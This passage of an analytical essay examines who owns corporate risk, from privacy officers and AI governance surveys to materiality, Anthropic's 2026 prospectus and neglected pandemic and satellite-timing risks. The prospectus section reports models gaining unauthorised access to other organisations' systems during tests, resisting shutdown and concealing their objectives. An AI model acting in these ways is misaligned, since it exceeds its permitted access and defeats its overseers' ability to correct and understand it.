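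Defenders of privacy officers could add that some of these engineers worked at start-ups, which may never have had a privacy officer. Engineers might also be unaware of an officer's influence, for example if the officer had persuaded executives to drop a project before it reached them. This reply works less well for Google, which had the kind of team that should have made a difference, although only a few former employees described it.

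Both studies suggest that outside pressure helps. Waldman found that companies that had faced strong regulatory action were better at building privacy into their designs, and the privacy officers in the other study credited the FTC.

Neither study offers much evidence that privacy officers had reached the fifth level of recognition, the power to stop something their company wanted to do. The strongest evidence comes from a German officer who had added a privacy review to the company's process for funding software. Project teams were told, in effect, "you get your money only if you get our approval". Another German officer said that managers remained fairly free to reject the privacy team's advice.

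Bamberger and Mulligan gave Solove the example of Yahoo. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese authorities information that identified a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, who went to prison. Several years later it went to a secret court to fight the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the change to the staff and programmes that Yahoo had built up in between. But Yahoo had also faced lawsuits and a hostile congressional hearing over Shi Tao, which would have made its executives more careful. The change may not have lasted. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly searched customers' incoming emails on behalf of US intelligence the year before, though Yahoo called the report misleading.

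### Who owns AI risk

Several occupations now claim responsibility for AI. IANS, which sells research and advice to security chiefs, claims in *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) that "the AI mission belongs to the CISO", the chief information security officer. Stuart's *Who in the C-Suite Should Own AI?* (2026) describes turf battles over AI agents that also involve the executives in charge of technology, operations, finance, personnel, risk and data. Stuart recommends settling who makes each kind of decision instead of looking for a single owner.

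IANS's own figures suggest that security chiefs have had little success with this claim at large companies. IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search asked 514 security chiefs which executive was primarily accountable for AI governance. Hinton (2026) gives the results in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*:

| Company's annual revenue | Respondents | Security chief accountable | Chief information officer accountable | Company has a head of AI security |
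|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | 44% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | no figure |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | 65% |

In the largest companies, 22 per cent of security chiefs named a chief AI officer or head of AI as the accountable executive, the most common answer. Across company sizes, 15 to 19 per cent said that no single executive was accountable. Most heads of AI security combined the role with another job, and only 18 per cent of the largest companies had someone in a dedicated post.

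Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Among the 73 largest companies, the chief AI officer's lead over the chief information officer, 22 per cent to 18 per cent, is only about three respondents. The security chief's fall from 26 to 7 per cent is much harder to attribute to chance.

The answers may also depend on who is asked. ITPro's *Businesses still don’t know who’s accountable for AI at executive level* reports that a quarter of the more than 1,800 executives Gartner surveyed named the chief information officer as primarily accountable for AI. Another 16 per cent named an AI leader, 12 per cent named the head of a business unit, and 12 per cent were unsure or thought the question didn't apply.

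A company can name an accountable executive and still divide the work confusingly. The standards organisation BSI reports that most organisations spread responsibility for AI strategy, risk and oversight across several roles. Boards are further behind. Hinton reports that 21 per cent of the largest companies, and 9 per cent of the others, have a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

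It matters which occupation takes charge of a risk, because people tend to define a problem in terms of the work they already know. At Google, people trained in security ran the privacy team, and engineers came to see privacy as protection against hackers. A security chief who takes charge of AI will probably concentrate on access and intrusions, and a lawyer on disclosure and liability. A chief information officer is often also responsible for getting AI into use quickly, so putting one in charge of its risks works only if a specialist outside that officer's department can object.

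None of these surveys asked specifically about catastrophic risk. An executive accountable for "AI governance" may spend the whole year on inaccurate chatbots and leaked customer data.

### What catastrophic-risk officers would need

Most companies that use AI could manage without a catastrophic-risk officer. The role makes the most sense at the few companies that develop the most capable models. Anthropic created a "responsible scaling officer" in its first scaling policy in 2023, but a handful of similar roles would be too few to form a profession yet.

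Privacy officers inherited the shared body of knowledge that a profession needs. In 1973 an American government report set out basic principles for handling personal data, and in 1980 the OECD published eight of its own, long before most companies had a privacy officer. A newcomer could learn these principles and check a product against them.

Specialists in catastrophic AI risk can draw on tests of what models can do, security standards and developers' safety policies. But experts still disagree about how a model might escape human control, and even about what counts as a catastrophe. A certificate in the subject would currently show that its holder knew the methods, but not that the methods worked. Training could start with better-understood dangers, such as AI help with making biological weapons, where people already have relevant expertise from other fields.

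Training also depends on cases. Privacy officers learned from each FTC action or data breach, but catastrophic-risk officers must prepare for events they hope never to see. Nuclear engineers have a similar difficulty. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects plants and circulates reports of minor failures, so that staff at one plant can learn from another's near miss. AI developers could likewise share reports of incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. They would have more to lose than privacy officers did, because a frank report may reveal what an unreleased model can do.

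It is easier to give an officer access to the board than to make them independent. French privacy officers had gained some access to their boards but lacked the job protection of their German counterparts. One French officer said of reporting violations to the regulator that "it's not in our culture to go denounce our company". Catastrophic-risk officers would be in a weaker position still, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. A privacy officer who falls out with one employer can apply to thousands of others, but a catastrophic-risk officer who had blocked a profitable launch might struggle to find another job in the field. Legal protection against dismissal would therefore matter more for them than it did for privacy officers.

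The officer would also need the power to withhold something the company wants. The German privacy team controlled the release of software budgets. The equivalent at an AI developer would be control over computing time, so that a large training run could not start until the officer approved it. Executives are unlikely to give up that power without outside pressure. American privacy officers became influential only after the FTC started bringing cases, and California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in could have a similar effect if it succeeds.

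## Whose losses count: climate disclosure and Anthropic's prospectus

An officer with the power to stop a training run would still have to decide whose losses to count. A delay that would cost the company $50 million may be hard to justify if the officer counts only what an accident could cost the company, but easy to justify if the officer also counts the losses of the people the accident would kill. Companies already make a similar choice every year when they decide what to disclose in their annual reports.

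### Two tests of what matters

Lawyers and accountants call a matter "material" if it is important enough that a company must disclose it. Under financial materiality, a company must disclose whatever a reasonable investor would consider important. Under impact materiality, it must disclose its significant effects on other people or the environment, even if those effects never cost the company anything.

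Suppose a paper mill lawfully discharges warm water into a river and kills the fish that a village downstream depends on. If no regulator fines the mill and no customer complains, the dead fish are material only under the impact test. A drought that leaves the mill without enough water to run is material only under the financial test. If the villagers sue for a large sum and win, the dead fish become material under both tests.

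American securities law uses the financial test. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court explained that applying it to an event that may never happen means weighing the event's probability against its magnitude for the company as a whole, so a very unlikely disaster can be material.

The European Union asks companies to apply both tests and report anything that meets either, an approach called double materiality. Under the standards it adopted in 2023, a company judges the severity of an impact by how grave it is, how widely it spreads and how hard it would be to undo. For possible harm to human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood, so a small chance of mass death would rank high.

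### What limited liability does to a catastrophe

Most large companies have limited liability. If one fails, its shareholders lose the value of their shares, but nobody can take their houses to compensate the people it harmed.

Imagine a chemical company worth $1 billion, with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that harms only outsiders. Assume that courts would make the company pay for all the damage until it had nothing left. The shareholders' expected loss each year is

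p × min(D, V)

where p is the probability of the accident, D is the damage, V is what the company is worth, and "min" means the smaller of the two.

| Damage if the accident happens | Expected damage per year | Shareholders' expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $1 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $1 million |

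A safeguard that halved the chance of the $100 billion accident would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year but save shareholders only $500,000. If it cost $3 million a year, a board that cared only about shareholders' money would reject it. The same board would approve a new process that added $5 million to annual profits and doubled the chance of the accident, because shareholders' expected losses would rise by only $1 million a year. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, because a court can't collect money that a company doesn't have.

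The cap matters less for a more valuable company. Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). A $100 billion accident, the financial threshold for "catastrophic" in Saeri and colleagues' expert survey, would equal about 7 per cent of that. If courts made Anthropic pay in full, its shareholders would have reason to take the whole loss into account.

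The survey's other threshold was a million deaths. American government agencies value preventing one death at around $13 million, which would put a million deaths at $13 trillion, almost nine times what Anthropic was worth. Its shareholders could lose no more than the company's value, so ten million deaths would cost them no more than one million would.

Victims would recover much less than the shareholders lost. Most of the $1.5 trillion reflects expected future profits and would vanish after a disaster. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the money Anthropic had on hand at $131 billion. The shares the company itself sold brought in about $79 billion more before fees (956 million shares at $83; Anthropic, 2026). Together, these sums are less than 2 per cent of $13 trillion, and lenders and suppliers would want some of the money.

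The example leaves out some reasons for caution. Executives have careers to protect and consciences. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money on all the others if one of them started a pandemic. Shareholders can also die in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to avoid one, but that reason doesn't grow with the number of strangers at risk, and few shareholders own enough of a company to influence it.

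### How climate change became a financial risk

Climate change is the best-known case of a harm to outsiders that companies came to treat as a risk to themselves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, but most banks and insurers treated climate change as an environmental matter for another 25 years.

In a speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London in September 2015, Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, argued that the worst effects of climate change would arrive after the period that decision-makers plan for. He called this the "tragedy of the horizon". Central banks look two or three years ahead when they set interest rates, and about a decade ahead when they consider financial stability. The harm falls on future generations, and the people in charge now have little direct reason to prevent it.

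Carney then gave the insurers reasons of their own to care. He described three ways in which climate change could cost financial firms money:

- physical risks, such as floods and storms that damage insured property;
- liability risks, if people harmed by climate change sue the companies they hold responsible;
- transition risks, if new laws or technologies suddenly make assets such as coal reserves worth much less.

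None of this was new to climate scientists, but Carney turned a harm to future generations into three kinds of loss that financial firms already knew how to handle. Hardy and Maguire's term "risk translation" fits what he did. An insurer could estimate storm losses with a model it already used, and a bank could ask what its loans to a coal company would be worth under a carbon tax.

Carney also chaired the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. That December, the Board set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, led by the businessman Michael Bloomberg. The Task Force published its recommendations in June 2017. It asked companies to make 11 disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Companies were to explain, for example, how their boards oversee climate risk and how their businesses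 would fare in different scenarios, including one in which governments hold warming to 2°C or less. The Task Force wanted all companies to describe their governance and risk management, but to disclose much of the rest only if it was material.

Companies adopted the recommendations in part. The Task Force's last status report, in 2023, found that 58 per cent of the public companies it reviewed had made at least five of the 11 disclosures for the previous financial year, and only 4 per cent had made all 11.

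Governments then began to require such reports. Britain started in 2021 with its largest listed companies, which could at first leave something out if they explained why. In 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board published a global standard that is based on the Task Force's work and uses the financial test. Each country can decide whether to impose it. The European Union went further with double materiality, but in December 2025 its negotiators agreed to limit the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover.

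In the United States, the SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024 by three votes to two, but it never took effect. The rule would have required larger companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they bought, but only if the figures were material to investors. The Commission had already dropped a proposal to include emissions by suppliers and customers. Republican-led states and business groups sued anyway, arguing that the SEC had no authority to make environmental policy, and the Commission suspended the rule within a month. In March 2025, under new leadership, it stopped defending the rule in court. That September the court put the case on hold until the SEC either defended the rule or reconsidered it.

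So a financial argument doesn't guarantee a lasting rule. A more basic limit is that a company can reduce its own climate risk without reducing anyone else's. In 2021 the mining company Anglo American spun off its South African thermal coal mines as a separate company, Thungela. Anglo American's shareholders could then sell their stake in the mines, but the mines kept producing coal.

### When British companies had to report their emissions

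Researchers can partly test whether disclosure changes what companies do or only what they publish. In 2013 Britain began requiring its listed companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with European ones that faced no such requirement.

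They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. With invented figures, suppose that British companies' emissions fell from 100 to 82.8 units after the rule, and those of their European peers from 100 to 90. The relative change is

(82.8 ÷ 100) ÷ (90 ÷ 100) − 1 = −0.08

The peers show what would probably have happened without the rule, for example because of a recession or cheaper gas, so only the further 8 per cent counts as the rule's effect. Downar and colleagues found roughly this effect, and the British companies' gross margins did not change significantly.

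The emissions data came from the European Union's carbon market, in which large industrial plants must report what they emit and hold a permit for every tonne. The researchers therefore didn't have to rely on the companies' annual reports, which is a strength of the study. Much of this information was already public, plant by plant, but the British rule made companies add up their emissions and put the total in a document that directors approve. This fits Ocasio's account of attention, because the rule changed where the number appeared and who had to look at it.

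Sorabh Tomar (2023) found that emissions from American plants fell by a similar amount, 7.9 per cent, after the US government began publishing them, and suggested that managers had used the figures to compare their plants with competitors'. If so, rivalry between managers caused part of the fall without pressure from investors.

The British result depends on assuming that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path. In 2013 Britain also began to tax the carbon in power stations' fuel, which could have reduced emissions by itself. Leaving power stations out of the comparison removes that problem, but no choice of sample can account for every difference between British and continental policy in those years.

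The study also cannot show that the world's emissions fell by the same amount. The carbon market covers only plants in Europe, so production that moved to Asia would look like a reduction. Within Europe, a company that emitted less could sell its spare permits to one that wanted to emit more.

This result is hard to apply to AI, mainly because the British companies had to disclose a quantity of harm, in tonnes. The figure measured their impact on others, although it appeared in a report for shareholders. A manager could compare it with last year's and try to lower it. The study offers little evidence that companies change their behaviour when they describe a danger in words.

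### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 for its share sale, describes the dangers of AI at great length. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk factors alone ran to about 69,800 words. The quantum computing company Quantinuum had used 50,400 in its filing, and Meta 15,600. The SEC requires a short summary of any risk section longer than 15 pages, and Anthropic's was 93 pages long.

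The length of Anthropic's risk disclosure proves little, since Quantinuum, which has not been accused of endangering humanity, wrote almost as much. The content is more unusual. Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that its safeguards "are incomplete", that people had already got around them, and that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to somebody developing chemical or biological weapons.

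According to Mills, Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. In one case a model found a password, made itself an administrator, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

A prospectus covers risks to an investment, so Anthropic had to explain how each danger would hurt the company. The table gives four examples from *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

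| What might happen | How Anthropic expects it to hurt the company |
|---|---|
| Models improve faster than Anthropic can develop safeguards | Safety incidents, intervention by regulators, damage to its reputation |
| Any developer's advanced model causes a serious accident | Damage to the whole industry's reputation, a public backlash, sweeping regulation |
| Data centres use scarce land, water and power | Public controversy, new requirements and charges |
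| Misaligned models, used inside Anthropic, undermine its work | Weaker safety research, flaws in its own systems and in future models |

Most of these routes resemble Carney's transition risks, because the harm reaches the company through new laws or changed opinion. Anthropic also expects lawsuits, and warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". It added that insurers might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Misbehaviour by models inside Anthropic is different, because it would hurt the company directly even if no regulator or journalist heard of it.

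Treating harm to the public as a financial risk to the company has some value. If an accident at a rival would lead to regulation of every AI company, Anthropic has a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful. But that reason depends on how the public and governments react. A disaster that nobody could trace to an AI model would barely affect the company's reputation. The errors in the British hospitals' software similarly went unrecognized until a health visitor noticed them.

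Financial materiality also provides no way to rank opposing dangers. Anthropic told investors that it might fail to get enough computing power to train competitive models, and also that its models might improve too quickly for its safety work to keep up. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. Shareholders can lose money if progress is too slow or too fast, but for everyone else the two dangers are hardly comparable.

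### How much the warning is worth

Before the filing, the website The State of AI argued that Anthropic had unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk, because the warnings set it apart as the careful developer. It said a prospectus is different because the company is legally liable for what it tells people deciding whether to buy.

Anthropic can be sued if it leaves a material risk out of its prospectus, but investors who lose money will find it hard to sue over a risk that the prospectus described. The company's lawyers therefore have good reason to include every risk. A warning in the risk factors can be sincere and also be a cheap way to protect the company from lawsuits.

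DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares, and that the price rose 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day. They may have thought the danger remote, but they could have taken it seriously and still bought. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. An investor who accepted the lower figure, and cared only about money, would take about 10 per cent off the value of a share, or $8.30 at the offer price of $83. That is less than the shares fell during the first day of trading, when they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17.

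### The objection that other people's costs are missing

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, accepts that Anthropic warned its investors thoroughly. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing discusses job losses, rogue agents and catastrophes only "as they might become a cost to Anthropic", and does not tell readers how the company's products might harm anyone else.

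Chakravorti and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed by each. His examples of people missing from the prospectus include a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on software, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing content. Chakravorti also found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned the loss of workers' skills.

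The examples are weaker than the argument. The Dutch fraud scandal began before Anthropic existed, and the Kenyan worker in the article Chakravorti links to was labelling text for OpenAI's systems. Both examples show the kinds of harm that a list of risks to investors leaves out, but Anthropic didn't cause either one.

Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". In it, Anthropic would disclose, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of the public. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says its reports so far describe effort instead of results.

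The Delaware report is a weak form of impact disclosure. A company must give it to its shareholders at least every two years, but doesn't have to follow any standard or have it audited. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to strike the balance the same law requires. A person harmed by a model would need another legal basis to sue.

Chakravorti says the prospectus did its job, and he wants another document for people other than investors. A prospectus exists to inform investors. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that companies have to set out the risks very clearly so that people can decide whether to take part. If a prospectus also listed harm to other people, it would be even longer, and buyers might find it harder to see what threatened their money. This is a fair defence of the prospectus, but it doesn't answer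 Chakravorti's call for a second document.

Even Anthropic's political critics have tended to argue on behalf of investors. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei after the filing that the risks needed more scrutiny "before they become intertwined with the public capital markets", and later complained that the share sale could threaten Americans' retirement savings and the financial system. She thus presented a threat to humanity partly as a threat of financial losses. Those are the losses she is best placed to raise, because she sits on the Senate committee that oversees the SEC.

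### The objection that Anthropic played the danger down

Mowshowitz complains instead that Anthropic wanted to look as much like a normal company as possible and so understated the danger even to investors. He points out that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats the difficulty of aligning its models as mostly an ordinary engineering problem. He also thinks it understated how much it would give up for safety.

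The wording supports him on extinction. The key sentence begins "Concerns have been raised", so Anthropic reports the worries of others, including some of its own staff, without saying whether it shares them or how likely it thinks extinction is. Amodei has been much more direct in public.

The charge is harder to sustain for other dangers. Anthropic said plainly that its models had shown abilities useful for making weapons and had resisted attempts to shut them down. According to Nolan, it also warned that models had become better at concealing their objectives, which might reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are.

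Disclosing the risk of catastrophe would fit the purpose of a prospectus. If Anthropic's leaders believe the chance is as high as Amodei has said, investors would want to know that too. A company can't be expected to defend a precise probability of extinction, but it could describe its worst case and say what would happen to the business, as the SEC asked companies to do for the Year 2000 problem.

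### OpenAI stays private

OpenAI had also been expected to list in 2026. On 11 September, Sam Altman told *Fortune* that it would not list that year, because "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports him saying that the company needed to be free to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company".

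Altman assumes that shareholders in a listed company would resist costly precautions, as the example of the chemical company suggests. But OpenAI had other reasons to wait, so the delay is weak evidence that it gave something up for safety. Ma notes that the *New York Times* had already reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, and that a main consideration then was the listing of SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then fallen sharply. Markets were still unsettled in September.

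Anthropic listed ten weeks later. DMNews reports that when trading opened, Amodei promised the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not give in to business pressure. Investors can now sell their shares if keeping that promise reduces their returns. OpenAI's private investors also expect a return, but they can't sell as easily after a bad quarter. Because OpenAI stayed private, it didn't have to publish a prospectus, so the public has no comparable list of what OpenAI thinks could go wrong.

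## Why well-documented risks stay marginal: pandemics and satellite timing

Anthropic warned its investors about catastrophes that have never happened, but before 2020 most American companies did not warn theirs about pandemics, even though there had been several and governments and experts had described the danger in detail. Governments and experts had also described what would happen if satellite navigation systems stopped broadcasting the time, and few boards discussed that danger either.

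### Why success stories mislead

Specialists documented operational risk, the Year 2000 problem, computer security, privacy and climate change years before large companies gave them owners and budgets. Pandemic and satellite timing risks were also well documented but stayed marginal, so good documentation alone does not get a risk onto the board's agenda.

The table tests that idea with invented figures for 100 risks.

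| | Became a priority | Stayed marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Experts had documented the risk | 9 | 81 |
| Experts had not documented it | 1 | 9 |

Experts had documented nine of the ten priorities and 81 of the 90 marginal risks. A documented risk therefore had a one-in-ten chance of becoming a priority (9 ÷ 90), the same as an undocumented one (1 ÷ 10). Documentation made no difference, which readers can see only by including the marginal risks in the right-hand column.

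Statisticians call this selection bias. The political scientist Barbara Geddes gave a well-known example in 1990. Scholars who studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan had suggested that repressing trade unions helped poor countries grow. When Geddes compared a much larger group of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, the relationship largely disappeared.

Cases of failure are also a biased sample. People remember the neglect of pandemic risk because a pandemic followed, but forget the many warnings that companies ignored without harm. Two failures can't establish why companies neglect risks in general, but they can show that a factor present in the successes, such as expert warnings, isn't enough by itself.

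### Pandemics in company filings before COVID-19

When the British government published its first National Risk Register in 2008, it gave pandemic influenza the highest potential impact of any risk on the list. Swine flu spread around the world the next year and killed an estimated 12,469 Americans. The World Health Organization and Bill Gates, among others, kept warning that something worse would come.

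Finance researchers later checked how many American companies had passed the warning on. They searched 2,427 annual reports filed in 2018 for 18 terms, including "pandemic", "SARS", "infectious disease" and "health concerns". They excluded healthcare and drug companies, which write about disease anyway, and reports in which a program could not find the "risk factors" section.

Only 509 companies, just under 21 per cent, used any of the terms. The word "pandemic" appeared in 12.6 per cent of the reports.

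Probably even fewer than 21 per cent of companies had thought about the problem, since a single mention was enough for a company to be counted. Half of the sweet and soft drink companies used one of the terms, and some of their "health concerns" may have been about sugar. The insurer CNO Financial used the word "pandemic" more than any other company, but its two paragraphs on the subject contained no specifics.

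The warnings also didn't match the damage. Three-quarters of restaurant and hotel companies used at least one term, compared with about 30 per cent of retailers and fewer than 6 per cent of oil companies. Oil shares fell by nearly 60 per cent between 3 February and 23 March 2020, though a price war between Saudi Arabia and Russia caused part of that. If companies had judged their exposure well, the industries that warned most should have lost most, giving a strong negative correlation between warnings and share returns. The correlation was slightly positive, at 0.137, which is indistinguishable from zero with fewer than 50 industries.

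Once the virus was spreading, 99.6 per cent of 3,644 listed American companies mentioned it in their filings from January to May 2020, according to *The Spread of COVID-19 Disclosures* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2020). This search covered a wider range of terms and more kinds of filing, but those differences can't account for a gap of almost 80 percentage points.

### What the silence meant

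Ignorance is the least likely explanation. Swine flu had occurred only nine years earlier, so every large company must have known that pandemics happen.

Companies may instead have judged that the risk wasn't specific to them. Under the SEC's rules at the time, companies were not supposed to list risks that could apply to any business, and a pandemic could hit almost all of them. Many had also disclosed the same exposure in other terms. *Firm-Level Risk Exposures and Stock Returns in the Wake of COVID-19* (Davis, Hansen and Seminario-Amez) used the risk factors in pre-pandemic reports to explain which shares fell on bad news about the virus. Shares fell more at companies whose reports showed high exposure to travel or traditional retail. An investor could therefore have learned that a company depended on people travelling without learning that a virus might stop them.

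This explanation doesn't fit the other risks that companies listed. Southwest Airlines warned about fires, floods, earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes, acts of war and computer viruses, but used none of the pandemic terms. Earthquakes and computer viruses are hardly more specific to airlines than an infectious disease that keeps passengers at home.

The third possibility is that nobody had the job of bringing up pandemics. By 2018 large companies had security chiefs who could write about computer viruses and insurance managers who thought about hurricanes, but few had anyone similar for epidemics. This explanation fits Southwest's list and also CNO's, since a life and health insurer employs people who study death rates. But word counts can't show who drafted a report or whom they consulted. One test would be whether companies with a medical director, or a continuity manager who had planned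 for bird flu, mentioned pandemics more often than similar companies without either.

Some companies may also have had a reason not to mention epidemic risk. KLU's *COVID-19 Paper* summarises research by Theile, Hoberg and Himme, which found that shares became more volatile at companies that had named the risk in reports filed in 2019. However, those companies may simply have been the most exposed to it.

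### How satellites became everyone's clock

Navigation satellites, such as the American Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites, carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time. A receiver works out its position from differences in when the signals arrive, but it can also be used as a clock, accurate to within a few tens of nanoseconds. The signal is free, and a receiver costs much less than a good atomic clock.

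Many industries came to rely on timing from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). The clocks in mobile phone masts have to match to within about 1.5 millionths of a second, and stock exchanges time-stamp every trade. National Grid's substations in Britain time-stamp their messages so that engineers can tell which fault came first. *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023) estimated that satellite timing saves National Grid about £4.5 million a year, mostly because the company doesn't need a separate cable network to distribute the time. National Grid gets this saving every year, but a long outage might never happen.

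Satellite timing signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. In 2017 a driver at Nantes airport in France forgot to switch off an illegal jamming device in a parked car, and the device delayed several flights. In January 2016 a retired GPS satellite passed the wrong time to others. Europe's Galileo system went down for six days in July 2019. A solar storm as big as the one in 1859 could cut off the signals from every system at once.

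Experts had been warning for decades about relying on GPS alone. A US presidential commission wrote in 1997 that doing so could create a "single point failure". In 2011 Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering found that backups were often absent or badly maintained.

### Estimates of the loss

The consultancy London Economics has twice estimated what an outage would cost Britain. *Economic impact to the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2017) put the loss at about £5.2 billion for five days. Flytkjær and Sabri, who work for the same firm, updated the estimate in 2021 to £7.6 billion for seven days and £1.4 billion for a single day. The government published their results in 2023.

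Most of the increase comes from assuming a longer outage, because the daily average rose only from £1.03 billion to £1.09 billion. More people were using satellite navigation, but better backups reduced the total by almost £1.2 billion.

These figures say little about timing, because most of the loss comes from not knowing where things are.

| Sector | Estimated loss over seven days |
|---|---|
| Emergency services | £3,534 million |
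| Road transport | £1,660 million |
| Shipping and ports | £1,500 million |
| Surveying | £527 million |
| Finance | none |
| Fixed and mobile telephone networks | none |
| Electricity | no estimate |
| Emergency services' radio network | unknown |

Ambulances would take longer to find callers, and automatic cranes in ports would stop. The industries that use the satellite signal mainly for timing appear at the bottom of the table, with a loss of zero or no figure. For telephone networks, Flytkjær and Sabri assumed that companies able to cope without the signal for five days could cope for seven. They also warn that they took interviewees at their word, and that some may have been complacent or reluctant to admit a weakness.

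### How well companies have prepared

The best evidence on preparation is *Resilient Time Dissemination Market Study* (Flytkjær, 2024), which examined ten uses of precise time in Britain, including in stock exchanges, mobile networks, power grids and data centres. All ten relied on satellites to some extent, and they generally had backups that would last two to five days.

The usual backup is a local atomic clock, which keeps time when the satellite signal stops but slowly drifts. If the clock drifts steadily by a millionth of a second a day, a phone mast that can tolerate an error of 1.5 millionths of a second can rely on it for a day and a half. A financial exchange that can tolerate an error of a thousandth of a second can rely on it for almost three years, which helps to explain why finance's estimated losses are zero.

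Flytkjær's figures for data centres show how little a company may gain from preparing further. A two-day outage would cost British data centres about £3.3 million in extra energy, and online shops about £3.2 million in lost sales. The central estimate of the chance of an outage is 0.2 per cent a year, so the expected loss is

0.002 × (£3.3 million + £3.2 million) = £13,000 a year

for the whole country. That is less than one junior engineer's salary. The figure is so low partly because Flytkjær considered only short outages, for which data centres have already bought clocks.

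The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) concluded in its *Report on Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Backup and Complementary Capabilities* (2020) that systems that would stop working without GPS would do so because of their owners' design choices. Alternatives were already on sale, and CISA mentioned several reasons for not adopting them, including cost, lack of information, the absence of any federal requirement and possibly an "underappreciation of the risk". It made an exception for the electricity industry, which had used GPS to become more efficient but could still run the grid without it.

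### Five explanations

One explanation for this kind of neglect is March and Shapira's finding that managers ignore very improbable outcomes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers two others, from a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986 because rubber rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather.

Hot gas had damaged the space shuttle's O-rings on flights before the Challenger disaster. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers tried several fixes, including extra putty, and that NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal because nothing terrible has followed from it. She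 rejected the account, given by investigators and journalists, that NASA managers knowingly overrode engineers' warnings to launch on time.

Vaughan's other term, structural secrecy, describes how an organisation's divisions keep people from learning what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. Information stays in one department or loses its force as it passes up through management.

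The sociologist Linsey McGoey studies people who do have a reason not to know. In *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012), she argues that ignorance can be an asset because it helps people deny liability after a crisis. Her main example is the US licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic that doctors linked to liver failure. The University of Essex's *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (2019) describes two ways of staying ignorant: stopping inconvenient facts from coming out and not asking the questions that would reveal them.

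The last explanation is diffuse responsibility. If many parties could deal with a danger, each may leave it to the others.

All five explanations predict that a company will do too little, so its inaction doesn't help to choose between them. Other evidence could.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Neglect of low probabilities | Executives spend more when someone restates the same odds over a longer period |
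| Normalisation of deviance | Records show staff relaxing their standards after each harmless failure |
| Structural secrecy | Specialists know about the danger and executives in the same company don't |
| Strategic ignorance | Someone with a motive for not knowing turns down a chance to find out |
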